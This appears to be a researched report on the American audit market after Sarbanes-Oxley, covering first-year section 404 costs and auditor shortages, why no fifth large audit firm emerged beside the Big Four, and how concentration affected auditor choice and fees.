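Some of the extra work in the first year was unnecessary. PCAOB inspectors found that most of the audit teams they reviewed had run separate audits of the accounts and the controls, although a single test could often have served both. Most teams also started with detailed controls over individual processes, when starting with company-wide controls could have shown them where less testing was enough. Most tested low-risk and high-risk areas in the same way, so they spent too much time on some accounts and, in some cases, too little on others. Nine accounting firms jointly wrote a framework for grading flaws in controls, and the PCAOB thought its apparent statistical precision could lead teams to spend more time on grading than they needed.

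The shortage of experienced people probably caused part of this waste. Inspectors saw teams relying on standard forms to decide matters such as which accounts and controls to test, when more input from senior staff might have helped. Experienced auditors can decide that a test is unnecessary, while junior auditors with a checklist are likely to perform it. A firm short of senior staff may therefore use more junior hours.

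The inspectors examined only parts of a limited selection of audits, and the PCAOB did not publish how many had each problem. The PCAOB had also written the standard, so it had some reason to blame the auditors' methods more than its own text. In the speech, the board member acknowledged that auditors were cautious partly because they feared how PCAOB inspectors would judge their work. An audit firm could be criticized by the regulator for leaving out a necessary test, whereas the client would probably pay for the hours spent on an unnecessary one.

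Companies' preparations drew on the same supply of accountants. An auditor could not design a client's controls and then give an opinion on them, so companies that needed outside help had to find it elsewhere, and some hired other accounting firms. In the first year, one large firm could be auditing a company's controls while a rival helped the company test them.

### Hours, fees and deadlines in the first year

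The most detailed cost figures come from Financial Executives International (FEI), an association of corporate finance managers. FEI asked its members twice in 2004 to estimate the cost of section 404, and in March 2005 it asked them to report the first-year cost. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* printed the averages.

| Average cost per company | Estimate, January 2004 | Estimate, July 2004 | Reported, March 2005 |
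|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own staff | $613,250 | $1,283,385 | $1,337,935 |
| Consultants, software and other outside costs | $732,100 | $1,037,100 | $1,716,987 |
| Auditor's fee for the internal control audit | $590,100 | $823,200 | $1,301,050 |
| Total | $1,935,450 | $3,143,685 | $4,355,972 |

The auditor's fee was more than double the January estimate and 58% above the July estimate. The 58% is not a rise over the previous year's audit fee. According to Accounting Today's *FEI Survey*, the 217 companies in the March 2005 survey had average revenue of $5 billion, so the averages describe large companies. FEI's members were paying these fees and wanted them lowered, which is a reason to treat the figures as the clients' account. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Compliance* (2004), respondents to the January survey forecast that their audit fees would rise by 38%.

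Auditor hours are harder to establish than fees. CIO Insight's *Public Companies Find SarbOx Compliance Expensive* reported that companies in the March 2005 survey used an average of 26,758 hours of their own staff's time and 8,340 hours from consultants, vendors and auditors combined. Auditors therefore spent at most 8,340 hours on average, equal to about four people working full time for a year. The $1.3 million fee gives another rough estimate, since it would buy about 6,200 hours at $210 an hour, an average rate that FEI reported for 2007. That would leave only about 2,100 hours for the consultants and vendors, who cost $1.7 million, or about $800 an hour. Software may explain part of that high rate, but auditors probably also charged more than $210 an hour and worked fewer than 6,200 hours.

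Even a modest average number of hours per report would have strained the firms. By 31 August 2005 companies had filed 3,230 auditors' reports on internal control, according to the PCAOB speech. If each took 2,000 hours, a quarter of the ceiling for large companies, the total would be about 6.5 million hours, or a year's work for some 3,200 people. Doing that work within four months would have taken about 9,700 people. The Big Four had about 71,000 American partners and professional staff, but many of them worked in tax or other services.

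The board member described the major firms as "scrambling for personnel" and bringing in people from their foreign offices, which did not always help efficiency or client relations. Companies added to the rush by starting late, so some auditors had to plan their work before the client had a complete set of controls.

In November 2004, the SEC gave companies with less than $700 million of publicly held shares 45 extra days to file their internal control reports. It also postponed a plan to cut larger companies' time to file annual reports from 75 days to 60. Like the relief for Andersen's clients in 2002, these changes gave auditors more time without adding staff.

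Of the 3,230 reports, 2,785 (86.2%) found no material weakness and 444 (13.8%) found at least one, while one auditor declined to give an opinion. The firms completed several thousand audits of a new kind in one season, at a high price and with uneven quality. The 444 adverse reports also suggest that the audits uncovered problems at companies that had been legally required to keep adequate controls for 27 years.

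### Fewer small clients at the Big Four

A firm that cannot hire enough auditors can give up some clients. In 2003 GAO predicted that the Big Four might become more selective about keeping smaller clients that were riskier or less profitable. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) compared the Big Four's clients in 2002 and 2006.

| Company's annual revenue | Big Four clients, 2002 | Share of companies | Big Four clients, 2006 | Share of companies |
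|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 1,606 | 44% | 794 | 22% |
| $100 million to $500 million | 1,190 | 90% | 907 | 71% |
| Over $500 million to $1 billion | 498 | 95% | 516 | 92% |
| Over $1 billion | 1,211 | 98% | 1,513 | 98% |

The Big Four readily took on Andersen's small clients in 2002. By 2006, however, they audited half as many of the smallest companies as they had four years earlier, though the total number of such companies had hardly changed. Across all sizes, they lost 775 clients, or 17%, but they gained 302 clients with more than $1 billion in revenue.

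The timing fits a shortage of staff. Many of the smallest companies were not yet required to have an internal control audit, so their audits had grown much less than those of larger companies. The Big Four needed people for their large clients and could free up staff by dropping small ones. But the table cannot show whether the company or the auditor ended each relationship. Some small companies probably left to save money, and some newly listed companies may have chosen a smaller firm from the start. Other small companies grew into a higher revenue band during the economic expansion of those years. Large audit firms also had reason to avoid risky clients after Andersen's collapse, whether or not they were short of staff. The figures are good evidence that small companies moved away from the Big Four, but weaker evidence that the Big Four pushed them out.

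The change at least used auditor capacity that large companies would not have. About three-quarters of the smallest companies in GAO's survey thought they had enough auditors to choose from, so most of those that left the Big Four seem to have found another firm.

### Phased deadlines, a lighter standard and an exemption

Regulators phased in section 404 much like a rationing scheme, though they never described it as one. US companies with a public float (the market value of shares held by outside investors) above $75 million had to comply first, for financial years ending on or after 15 November 2004, according to Accounting Today's *SEC Approves PCAOB Internal Control Standard* (2004). Smaller companies, foreign companies and those with only registered debt had until years ending on or after 15 July 2005, as the PCAOB announced when the SEC approved the standard. Auditors would therefore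 begin with the companies in which investors had the most money and could learn from them before starting on the rest.

The second date never took effect for small American companies, because the SEC postponed it several times. Their managers began reporting on controls for fiscal years ending in or after December 2007, and the SEC eventually set June 2010 as the start of the auditor's part. In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The act permanently exempted companies with a public float below $75 million from section 404(b).

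Cost was the reason most often given for the exemption. Parts of an internal control audit, such as planning and walkthroughs, have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of sales at a company with $50 million in sales than at one with $5 billion. Opponents argued that small companies have fewer employees to divide responsibilities among, so their controls may need more checking. Investors in exempt companies still receive the managers' report, but without an auditor's opinion on it. Congress widened the exemption in 2012 by giving many newly listed companies up to five years' relief, and the SEC widened it again in 2020 by exempting most companies with annual revenue below $100 million.

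For the companies that remained covered, the PCAOB tried to reduce the hours per audit. In its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Auditing Standard No. 2* (May 2005), it told auditors to combine the two audits and adapt their work to the client's risks. Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced No. 2 in 2007. Journal of Accountancy's *Auditing* (2007) dates the change to May and Accounting Today's *PCAOB Sees Room for Improvement in AS5 Audits* to 12 June. The new standard was meant to focus auditors on the matters most likely to cause a material misstatement, remove unnecessary procedures and allow simpler audits of simpler companies. It dropped the separate opinion on management's assessment and the "principal evidence" rule, and it let auditors take account of what they had learned in earlier years.

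The PCAOB's rewrite of the standard weakens its earlier suggestion that the waste came mainly from how auditors applied it. But costs had started to fall before the rewrite. PLANSPONSOR's *SOX Compliance Costs Less in Second Year* (2006) reported that total costs for the 238 companies in FEI's survey averaged $3.8 million for 2005, down 16.3%, and that auditors' internal control fees fell 13%. Inspectors also found that second-year audits were more efficient because auditors had more experience and time. Some of the later savings would therefore probably have come without a new standard.

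*FEI Survey* put the average internal control fee for 2007, the first year under Auditing Standard No. 5 for most companies, at $846,000, down 5.4% from 2006. This was 23.7% of total audit fees, which implies an average total of about $3.6 million. Companies with centralised operations had lower compliance costs, which is consistent with the rules on multiple locations. FEI's sample changed each year, so the fall from $1.3 million to $846,000 overstates what a typical company saved. In a separate survey published in 2009, SEC staff found that the average cost of complying with section 404 fell by about a fifth after the 2007 changes.

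Fewer hours on internal controls did not make audits cheaper overall. According to Treasury & Risk's *SOX Costs Drop, Overall Audit Costs Rise* (2008), auditors' average hourly rate for all audit work rose 5% in 2007, to about $210, which more than cancelled the saving. Scarcity would be expected to raise hourly rates, and market participants told GAO that fees had risen because of the extra work and the higher cost of hiring, training and keeping qualified staff. However, sellers with market power could also raise prices in this way.

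### The supply of auditors up to 2026

Lighter standards and exemptions reduce demand for auditor hours, but lasting growth in supply depends on people entering the profession. A partner who signs an American audit report must be a certified public accountant (CPA). For many years, nearly every state required candidates to complete 150 credit hours of higher education, about a year more than a bachelor's degree, pass an examination and gain a year of work experience. Recruitment weakened in the late 2010s. According to the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's trade body, about a third fewer people took the CPA examination for the first time in 2021 than in 2016.

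The total number of accountants is a poor measure of audit capacity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.6 million accountants and auditors in 2024, and state licensing boards listed about 650,000 active CPAs in the middle of the decade. Most of them prepare accounts, manage budgets or work on tax, and a licensed accountant in a company's finance department adds no audit hours during the reporting season. Moving them into auditing would take higher pay or better working conditions, and they would need recent audit experience before they could lead a large engagement.

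Several states have shortened the route into the profession. Ohio and Virginia were among the first, letting candidates qualify from January 2026 with a bachelor's degree, two years of work experience and the examination. The change replaces the extra year of study with a second year of paid work, so firms could gain a junior auditor a year earlier. Producing more partners will take much longer, since most auditors need at least ten years to reach that level.

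In the first year of section 404, large firms brought staff from foreign offices to the United States, but they now send much of the work overseas. Umesh (2026) reported in *Big Four's offshore audit model draws scrutiny from UK regulator* that the Big Four had spent more than a decade building offshore teams, particularly in India, to cut costs, find trained staff and work across time zones. Mid-tier firms have also built offshore teams as qualified accountants have become harder to find in Britain.

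The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, raised concerns about offshore audit teams in its annual quality report of 22 July 2026. Offshore staff used to do mainly routine testing and administration, but the FRC said some now do work that involves professional judgement. Over the following year, it plans to monitor how the largest firms manage these teams. It also questioned how well British firms can oversee work elsewhere in their international networks, which usually consist of separately owned national partnerships.

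Evidence on the scale and quality of offshore work is limited. About a quarter of KPMG's British audit staff work offshore, according to the firm's own transparency report, but their share of audit hours may differ. Two auditors at Big Four firms told the *Financial Times* that they worried about the quality of some offshore work, but their accounts don't show how common the problem is. The FRC's concern is about a risk that firms need to manage, and doesn't establish that offshore teams have caused failed audits. Offshoring can relieve a shortage of people to carry out tests more easily than a shortage of experienced auditors to supervise them, and offshore teams are likely to need more supervision as they exercise more judgement.

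Automation could save audit hours because an auditor has less to test each year when a company replaces a manual control with a reliable automated one. In the PCAOB's example, one payment was enough to test the software, while testing the employee's work took 25 daily reports. Auditors can also use software to examine every transaction in an account instead of a sample, though someone still has to investigate the unusual items it finds. The PCAOB amended its standards in 2024 to clarify how auditors should use such analysis, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

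Audit firms have announced large investments in artificial intelligence and often predict that it will make audits quicker and better. In 2025 the FRC reviewed the use of automated tools at the six largest British firms and found that the firms did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

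## Why no fifth large audit firm emerged

Andersen's collapse left about 2,400 public companies needing a new auditor, and the internal control audits that followed raised their audit fees. Nearly all of Andersen's larger clients moved to the Big Four. No other firm has since grown big enough to compete for the audits of the largest companies, even though growing demand and higher prices attract new competitors in most markets. In 2003 GAO described the barriers that kept smaller firms from competing for these audits, and it did not expect market forces to remove them.

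### Staff and industry expertise

Auditing a large national or multinational company can take hundreds of people. In 2002 KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four, had 12,502 partners and professional staff in the United States, while Grant Thornton, the next largest firm, had 2,380. An audit that needed 300 people would have occupied 2% of KPMG's workforce and 13% of Grant Thornton's. These headcounts include many people who worked in tax or consulting.

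A firm needs large clients to pay for a large audit staff, but it also needs the staff before a large company will engage it. If it recruits first, it has to pay auditors before it has work for them. It may also lose them, because the Big Four can offer higher pay and more varied work. The shortage of auditors after 2002 made recruiting harder. In 2006 the next four largest firms together had over 2,600 fewer professional staff than KPMG, according to GAO's 2008 study.

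Auditors learn an industry by auditing several companies in it, so a firm without such clients has trouble building expertise. One smaller firm, which knew manufacturing and distribution, told GAO that it would not take on a financial institution. The audit committee chairman of a large insurer considered industry expertise the most important factor in choosing an auditor and doubted that smaller firms had enough of it.

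For the 2008 study, GAO asked large companies that would not use a smaller firm to rate their reasons, and asked smaller firms that wanted large clients to rate their obstacles. The table gives the share that rated each reason or obstacle as great or very great.

| Reason or obstacle | Large companies | Smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity (companies) or finding and keeping staff (firms) | 92% | 58% |
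| Knowledge of accounting and auditing standards | 80% | 21% |
| Industry expertise | 67% | 17% |
| Geographic or international reach | 66% | 33% |
| Reputation with clients | 65% | 50% |
| Standing with investors, banks and underwriters | 54% | 54% |

The companies and the audit firms both put capacity or staffing first. They disagreed most about expertise, which worried the companies about four times as often as it worried the firms. Neither group was a neutral judge, since the firms had reason to think well of their own skills and many of the companies had probably never used a smaller auditor. Only about 25 firms answered, so one reply moves a percentage for the firms by about four points.

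### International networks

Each of the Big Four is a network of separate national firms that share audit methods, support systems and quality controls. A multinational needs auditors in every country where it has large operations, and the lead auditor has to rely on their work to sign a single opinion. In 2002 the Big Four averaged over 75,000 professional staff worldwide, excluding partners, while the next three American firms with global operations averaged just over 14,000.

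Smaller firms also join international networks, and each of the four midsize firms belonged to one by 2007. Market participants told GAO that these networks were loose associations whose members shared fewer resources and had less uniform standards. Tighter control would be more reassuring to multinationals, but it could make members liable for one another's audits, and the firms kept the networks loose partly to avoid that.

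Peat Marwick Mitchell gained its European network through its 1987 merger, but by 2002 a new rival would have found few merger partners with similar networks. The Big Four already dominated large audits abroad, so the strongest national firms were probably already their members.

### Reputation with investors and banks

In GAO's 2003 survey, 121 of 148 large companies said reputation or name recognition would matter greatly if they had to choose a new auditor. Some companies thought smaller firms could audit certain large national companies, but that boards of directors might not consider them. Directors also risk more criticism if something goes wrong after they recommend an unfamiliar firm instead of the usual choice.

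Investment banks preferred large auditors partly because they knew the names and partly for a financial reason. If a share sale leads to a lawsuit and the auditor cannot pay its part of the settlement, the underwriting bank may have to pay more. Even a smaller firm that had done excellent audits for years could lack the money that underwriters wanted an auditor to have.

Smaller firms' share of audits of companies going public rose from 18% in 2003 to 40% in 2007, but most of the companies were small. Among companies with more than $150 million in revenue, their share rose from zero to about 13%. Two of the four midsize firms also told GAO that they had lost clients that wanted another auditor, often one of the Big Four, for a share sale. Smaller firms therefore tended to lose clients just as those clients were becoming large enough to build a firm's reputation.

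PCAOB inspections could in principle help a smaller firm prove its quality, but many market participants told GAO that the published reports were too incomplete to judge a firm by, and some said they often came late. More recent results have given boards a reason for caution. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports that in the 2025 inspections, auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 8% of the Big Four audits reviewed, 34% of BDO's and 33% of Grant Thornton's. The PCAOB chooses audits largely by risk and reviewed fewer than 30 at each of the two smaller firms, so the rates do not describe a typical audit. BDO's rate had also fallen from 86% in 2023.

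### Lawsuits and insurance

Shareholders who lose money in a corporate failure often sue the auditor, and settlements tend to grow with the company's market value. Only a firm with thousands of clients can spread this risk. Enron's audit fee of about $25 million in 2000 was equal to an eighth of Grant Thornton's American audit revenue in 2002. Grant Thornton could have come to depend on the fees from a client of that size, and lawsuits could have bankrupted it if the client failed.

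Litigation was a serious danger to firms just below the top tier. Laventhol & Horwath, then the seventh-largest American accounting firm, filed for bankruptcy in 1990, partly because class actions had damaged its reputation and kept new clients away. In 2007 a jury found BDO Seidman liable for $521.7 million, more than the firm's 2002 American revenue of $353 million. A Florida appeals court later overturned the verdict.

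In 2003, 38 of the 46 firms that answered GAO's question said litigation and insurance had raised their costs to a moderate or great extent. Insurers had raised premiums and deductibles and limited coverage, and some smaller firms had restricted their work to private companies or were considering it. The Big Four could not buy insurance against the largest claims either, but they had more partners and revenue to absorb a loss.

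### Partnership capital and state licences

A traditional audit partnership cannot issue shares, so it has to borrow, merge or ask its partners for money. Banks may be reluctant to lend because an accounting firm has little collateral. To raise $100 million in 2002, Grant Thornton would have needed about $320,000 from each of its 312 partners, while KPMG would have needed about $65,000 from each of its 1,535. Still, a representative of one midsize firm told GAO in the 2008 study that a lack of capital had not held back his firm's growth.

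State licensing was a smaller obstacle. Each state licenses its own accountants, so an audit across several states could require a temporary permit in each. In July 2003 only 23 of the 54 American jurisdictions had agreed to recognise one another's licences as equivalent. A firm with offices across the country already had licensed staff in most places, while a regional firm had to pay for licensed staff in new places as it grew. By 2007 only 27% of the firms that focused on smaller companies called licensing a great or very great impediment. Nearly every state has since allowed accountants licensed elsewhere to work there without a second licence, but a fifth large firm has still not emerged.

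### A simulated merger of five mid-tier firms

GAO also tested whether smaller firms could merge to create a rival to the Big Four. It used an economic model that Rajib Doogar of the University of Illinois and Robert Easley of the University of Notre Dame published in 1998. They ran the model with data for 5,448 industrial companies in 2002.

In the model, audit firms compete for each client by bidding the extra cost of doing that audit. The client hires the lowest bidder and pays the second-lowest bid. Bidding continues until no client can find a lower price. The model can also include a switching cost, so that a client moves only if the saving is large enough.

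In the model, each firm has a fixed number of partners and hires as many staff as it needs. Every additional audit leaves the partners less time for each client, which raises the cost of the next audit and stops the cheapest firm from taking the whole market. The model measures a client's size by the logarithm of its total assets, which predicts audit hours well.

GAO's model measures a firm's efficiency by its ratio of staff to partners, but GAO defined this ratio in two opposite ways. The model's results make sense only if more staff per partner means lower costs. With no switching costs, PwC, which had 8.3 staff per partner, increases its market share from 19.0% to 22.4%, while BDO Seidman, which had 4.4, drops from 3.1% to 0.7%.

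The model predicted that the Big Four would audit 64.0% of the companies in 2002, close to the actual 62.2%. For companies with more than $250 million in assets, it predicted 96.3%, and the actual figure was 97.0%. Price competition could therefore have produced a very concentrated market even without the effects of reputation, foreign networks or lawsuits. However, this fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model starts from each firm's existing number of partners and staff, which already reflected its clients.

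For the merger test, GAO combined the five firms with the most partners below the Big Four: Grant Thornton, BDO Seidman, BKD, McGladrey & Pullen and Moss Adams. The table shows market shares by the logarithm of client assets.

| Case | The five firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| Actual market, 2002 | 8.6% | 68.0% |
| Model without a merger | 4.5% | 70.1% |
| Merger, no efficiency gain | 4.2% | 70.4% |
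| Merger, some efficiency gain | 6.4% | 68.9% |
| Merger, as efficient as the Big Four | 11.2% | 65.4% |

GAO's main text gives the five firms' combined share after a merger with no efficiency gain as 4.5%, but its detailed results give 4.5% as the share before the merger and 4.2% as the share after it.

GAO emphasised that even the best case added only 2.6 percentage points to the five firms' actual share of 8.6%. This compares a simulated share after the merger with a real share before it. In the model, the five firms started with only 4.5%, about half their real share, and the best case more than doubled that to 11.2%. KPMG, the smallest of the Big Four, had a simulated share of 10.9% before the merger, so by this measure the merged firm would have been about as large as KPMG.

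The best case assumes that the five firms could have hired roughly 3,400 more professionals when every audit firm was short of staff. The five had 1,440 partners, nearly as many as KPMG, but only 6,921 other professionals, and they would have needed the extra hires to match KPMG's ratio of about seven staff per partner.

The 11.2% share is also a poor measure of the merged firm's presence among the largest clients. Logarithms compress differences in size, so a company with $10 billion in assets counts for only about a quarter more than one with $100 million, if assets are measured in dollars. The merged firm could have reached 11.2% mainly through small and medium-sized clients.

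The model also assumes that lawsuits cost nothing and that clients care only about price, which favours a newcomer with a less familiar name. It covers only industrial companies, and it calculates staff-to-partner ratios from whole firms, including their tax and consulting staff. The results suggest that a merger could have created a larger competitor for ordinary audits, but they do not show that multinationals would have hired it.

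### Whether mid-tier firms wanted the largest clients

The smaller firms that GAO interviewed for the 2003 study did not want to merge with firms of similar size. Some saw no economic benefit, and others wanted to keep their character. Many of the largest firms below the Big Four said they had plenty of room to grow among private companies and medium-sized public ones, without the legal risks of auditing very large companies. None of the firms interviewed, including the Big Four, expected a smaller firm to grow enough to compete for the largest clients in the near future.

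The Sarbanes-Oxley limits on non-audit services gave mid-tier firms another reason not to audit large companies. A mid-tier firm could sell a large company services that its auditor could no longer provide, with less legal risk than auditing, but would lose those fees if it became the company's auditor.

In GAO's 2007 survey, 74% of the midsize and smaller firms were not interested in auditing more large public companies, and 21% were willing. GAO (2008) received answers from 251 of the 434 eligible firms, and reported only on the 118 that had at least five public clients. Only four of the 118 were midsize firms, and most of the others were far too small to audit a multinational. The 74% is therefore weak evidence about the few firms that might have joined the top tier. Some firms may also have said they did not want large clients because they did not expect to win any.

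All four midsize firms expected to audit more public companies within five years, but they hoped to grow among clients that could use a firm of their size.

### Market shares in 2025 and 2026

The latest American count, Ideagen's *Who audits public companies 2026* (2026), covers 6,286 companies registered with the SEC and 230 audit firms. Deloitte audited 926 of the companies, EY 799, PwC 744 and KPMG 639, for a combined 3,108, or 49%. Accountancy Vanmorgen, a Dutch accounting news site, reported a Big Four share of 51% from the same count. That figure is higher because it excludes special purpose acquisition companies, which are shell companies created to buy another business. They make up 4% of registrants, and the Big Four audit none of them.

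GAO put the Big Four's share at 78% for 2002, but that figure came from a different directory and probably covered a different set of companies. In the sample used for the merger model, their share that year was only 62%. GAO's 2008 study is a better comparison because it used data from Audit Analytics (now owned by Ideagen), which also produced the new count. The study's figures by company size imply that the Big Four audited about 67% of public companies in 2002 and 53% in 2006. If the study and the new count cover similar sets of companies, nearly all of the fall came within four years of Andersen's collapse, as small companies moved to other firms.

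According to Ho and Flook, the Big Four audit about 80% of the American market by company value. This is hard to reconcile with Ideagen's figure that they audit about 90% of large accelerated filers, an SEC category for companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares. The Big Four's clients tend to be the largest in any group, so their share by value should be higher than their share by number. The discrepancy may arise because the 80% counts only the four American firms and leaves out foreign companies listed in the United States, which often use a Big Four firm in their own country.

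In May 2026, the Big Four audited 97 of the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Accountancy Vanmorgen also reported that midsize firms had increased their number of clients in the FTSE 250, the next 250 companies by size, from nine to 43 in ten years. BDO alone went from two to 24. British regulators have encouraged this growth since the construction company Carillion failed in 2018.

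The growth in midsize firms' share of FTSE 350 audits has probably slowed. They audit three FTSE 100 companies and 43 FTSE 250 companies, or 13% of the FTSE 350. Their share was also 13% in 2023 and 2024, up from 6% in 2020, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025). All 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another, and no company left the Big Four in 2023 either.

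The same 13% of audits brought in only 2% of FTSE 350 audit fees in 2024, or roughly £0.6 million per client for the firms outside the Big Four, compared with £4.4 million for the Big Four. Midsize firms therefore now compete seriously for smaller listed companies but have won little of the most valuable work. The Big Four have meanwhile concentrated on bigger audits. Bloomberg Tax's *UK Big Four Lose Listed Clients, Focus on Large Audits* (2026) reported that all four lost listed clients in the three months to 11 February, while the total value of the companies they audited rose.

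### Mergers and private equity

Two recent American mergers created larger mid-tier firms. CBIZ, a publicly traded business services company, acquired Marcum in 2024, and Baker Tilly merged with Moss Adams in 2025. Both combined firms entered the American top ten by number of SEC clients. But no two of the five firms in GAO's simulated merger have combined in the more than two decades since. Moss Adams is now part of Baker Tilly, and the other four remain in separate firms: Grant Thornton, BDO, RSM (formerly McGladrey) and Forvis Mazars, which includes BKD.

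The merged firms gained many clients at first. In 2025 CBIZ gained more clients than any other auditor and ranked second to KPMG in audit fees gained, with Baker Tilly third, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup*. Many of these gains probably came from clients that moved with Marcum and Moss Adams, which would change the name of their auditor without increasing competition.

Results in 2026 were weaker. In the first quarter, CBIZ gained seven more clients than it lost, while Baker Tilly lost four and gained none, according to Ideagen's *Auditor Changes Roundup* (2026). In the second quarter, CBIZ lost a net four clients and Baker Tilly a net five, according to Ideagen's *Auditor changes roundup Q2 2026* (2026). The clients KPMG gained that quarter were worth $21.7 billion more than those it lost, nearly as much as Baker Tilly's net gain of $22.6 billion in all of 2025.

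Outside investors have also found a way around the limits on partnership capital. State laws generally require accountants to control an audit firm, so the firm splits in two. Investors buy the company that does the tax and consulting work, while the accountants keep the audit firm and lease staff, offices and equipment from the company. The audit firm's partners can use the sale proceeds, or loans from the new company, to expand. McGladrey had this kind of structure by 2006, when the tax preparation company H&R Block owned its non-audit business. In 2024, private equity investors bought majority stakes in the non-audit businesses of Grant Thornton's American firm and Baker Tilly.

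In GAO's 2007 survey, 63% of the firms thought that structures allowing outside investment would do little or nothing to increase their market share. Later evidence is more favourable, though limited. Bloomberg Law's *Outside Cash Helps UK Mid-Sized Firms Grab Listed Company Audits* (2025) linked outside money to midsize firms' growth in the FTSE 250, but these firms remained locked out of the very largest audits.

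Outside investment makes it easier for a firm to buy a competitor or new technology without asking its partners for money. But acquisitions mostly bring in people who were already auditing for another firm, so they add little to the overall supply of experienced auditors. Outside investment can also add conflicts of interest, because independence rules may prevent the firm from auditing companies that its investor controls. Investors who want a return within a few years may prefer tax and consulting work to competing for multinationals' audits, which is slow and legally risky.

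Business Today's *Big Four gap* (2026) traces the lack of a large Indian audit firm partly to a 1949 law that barred accounting firms from taking money from outside investors and restricted their advertising. Of India's 100,138 registered firms in October 2025, only 2,129 had six or more partners. Yet the American firms that became the Big Four also grew large as partnerships without public shareholders, and under a similar ban on advertising until the 1970s. They grew with their clients over many decades, whereas a new rival would have to persuade companies that are already large to leave an auditor that can serve them.

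## What concentration did to choice and fees

Because no fifth firm appeared, a large company that wanted to change auditor after 2002 had at most three alternatives. It might have to rule out some of them because they sold it other services or knew too little about its industry. Fewer sellers can mean higher prices, and audit fees rose steeply after 2002. But audits also required more work in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from concentration.

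### What large companies said about their choice

GAO's *Accounting Firm Consolidation* (2003) reports a survey of 159 finance chiefs at Fortune 1000 companies, the largest in America by revenue. All 159 companies had a Big Four auditor, and 88% would not consider a smaller one. If they had to change auditors, 94% said they would have three or fewer alternatives, and 61% said exactly three. Of those who named an ideal number of large audit firms, 86% wanted more than four.

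Few of them wanted the government to act. Most (62%) suggested no steps to increase competition, and 79% of those who answered a question about breaking up the Big Four opposed the idea. They had used the same auditor for 19 years on average, and 80% were satisfied with it.

GAO asked again in 2007, this time questioning the heads of audit committees, the board committees that hire the auditor. It sampled 595 companies of all sizes and received 406 usable replies. The table compares the answers for large companies.

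| Large companies that | 2003 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw three or fewer alternatives | 94% | 82% |
| Thought they had too few alternatives | 43% | 57% |
| Would not, or probably would not, use a firm below the Big Four | 88% | 86% |

In 2007, about 60% also thought there was too little competition for their audits. Companies were less happy with their choice of auditor in 2007 than in 2003, although a smaller share reported having three or fewer alternatives. The difference may reflect who answered, since finance chiefs work with the auditor every day and audit committees answer to shareholders. The 2007 results also have a margin of error of up to 12 percentage points, and GAO did not claim that the 2003 replies represented all large companies. Both surveys indicate that choice was limited, but they are poor evidence that it was shrinking.

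Smaller companies had more options. In 2007, only 34% of small companies saw three or fewer alternatives, and over 40% saw at least six. About half of midsize companies would consider a midsize audit firm.

Large companies' behavior matched what they told GAO. According to GAO, only 102 of about 870 changed auditor between January 2003 and June 2007, or roughly one in 40 each year. Seven left a Big Four firm for a midsize one, seven left a smaller firm for a Big Four firm, and the other 88 moved from one Big Four firm to another.

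Companies may rarely change auditor because they are satisfied or because changing is expensive. Of the large companies that had not recently changed, 44% gave the time, effort and cost as an important reason. In a separate GAO survey in 2003, more than two-thirds of companies and audit firms expected a change to raise their combined first-year costs by more than 30%. Of the companies that did change, 69% wanted better service, 67% wanted a better working relationship, and only 26% wanted lower fees.

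### Conflicts of interest and industry expertise

GAO used an invented oil company to show how a choice of four audit firms could shrink to one. The company operates in many countries, believes that only the Big Four can audit it, and has a policy of changing auditor every seven years, which rules out its current auditor. A second firm runs its internal audit, the function that checks a company's own controls, so independence rules bar that firm from the job. A third firm does not bid because its oil clients are all small. That leaves the fourth firm, which probably knows it is the only candidate when it sets its price.

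The company could regain a second candidate by ending the internal audit contract, but it would first have to find another supplier. Some companies told GAO that they planned ahead by keeping at least one large firm free of work that auditors may not do for their clients, sometimes by giving that work to smaller firms. In 2007, 96% of large companies bought some non-audit services from a Big Four firm. But an auditor could legally provide many of these services, and only 9% of the large companies that had kept their auditor since 2003 called the independence rules a very important reason for staying.

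In practice, the rules can also narrow a company's choice more than the law requires. One finance chief in the 2003 survey ruled out a firm that shared the company's internal audit work. The same finance chief thought it would be hard to hire another firm that did the company's tax work, although the rules do not ban tax work.

A Big Four firm could realistically decide not to bid for an audit, because some of the four did little work in many industries. GAO found that each of the Big Four audited at least 10% of the assets in only 16 of the 49 industries it examined. In petroleum and coal products, PwC and EY together audited the six largest listed companies and 95% of the industry's assets in 2002. The finance chief of one utility thought only one other Big Four firm had a practice that would understand the company's industry.

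GAO also counted the audit firms whose clients held at least 25% of an industry's assets and found only one or two in 48 of the 49 industries. This is less striking than it sounds, because four firms could all reach 25% only by dividing the whole industry equally. The 10% test is more useful, but a few large companies hold most of the assets in many industries, so one big client can decide whether a firm passes. A firm with a small share may still have the skills to audit another large company.

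In 2006, the audit market was still more concentrated in some industries than overall. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), based on audit fees, was 2,300 for the whole market and over 3,500 for utilities. Over 90% of the large companies in the 2003 survey were willing to share an auditor with a competitor, so few would have ruled out a firm because it audited a rival.

### Fees from 1989 to 2002

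The mergers of 1989 reduced the Big Eight to six firms, but fees did not rise afterwards. GAO reviewed two academic studies of the question. Menon and Williams used the actual fees of a small sample of companies and found that the average fee, adjusted for inflation, fell from $3.4 million in 1989 to $2.8 million in 1997, with no sign that the mergers had raised fees permanently. Ivancevich and Zardkoohi divided each audit firm's revenue by the assets it audited and found that this ratio fell between 1989 and 1996, both at the merged firms and at their rivals.

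Both measures are imperfect guides to price. Fees grow more slowly than clients do, so revenue divided by assets can fall just because companies grow. Auditors may also have done less work for each client, and only the firms know what they charged per hour. Some experts thought that firms sold audits cheaply in those years to win consulting work. If so, low audit fees do not prove that the audit market was competitive.

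The Manufacturers Alliance, a trade association, surveyed about 130 companies and found that audit fees fell as a share of revenue until 1995, then rose slightly until 1999. GAO's rough estimate, based on the revenues of the largest firms, also began to rise in 1995. The merger that created PwC came in 1998, so it cannot have started the increase. Audit fees at S&P 500 companies rose by an average of 27% in 2002.

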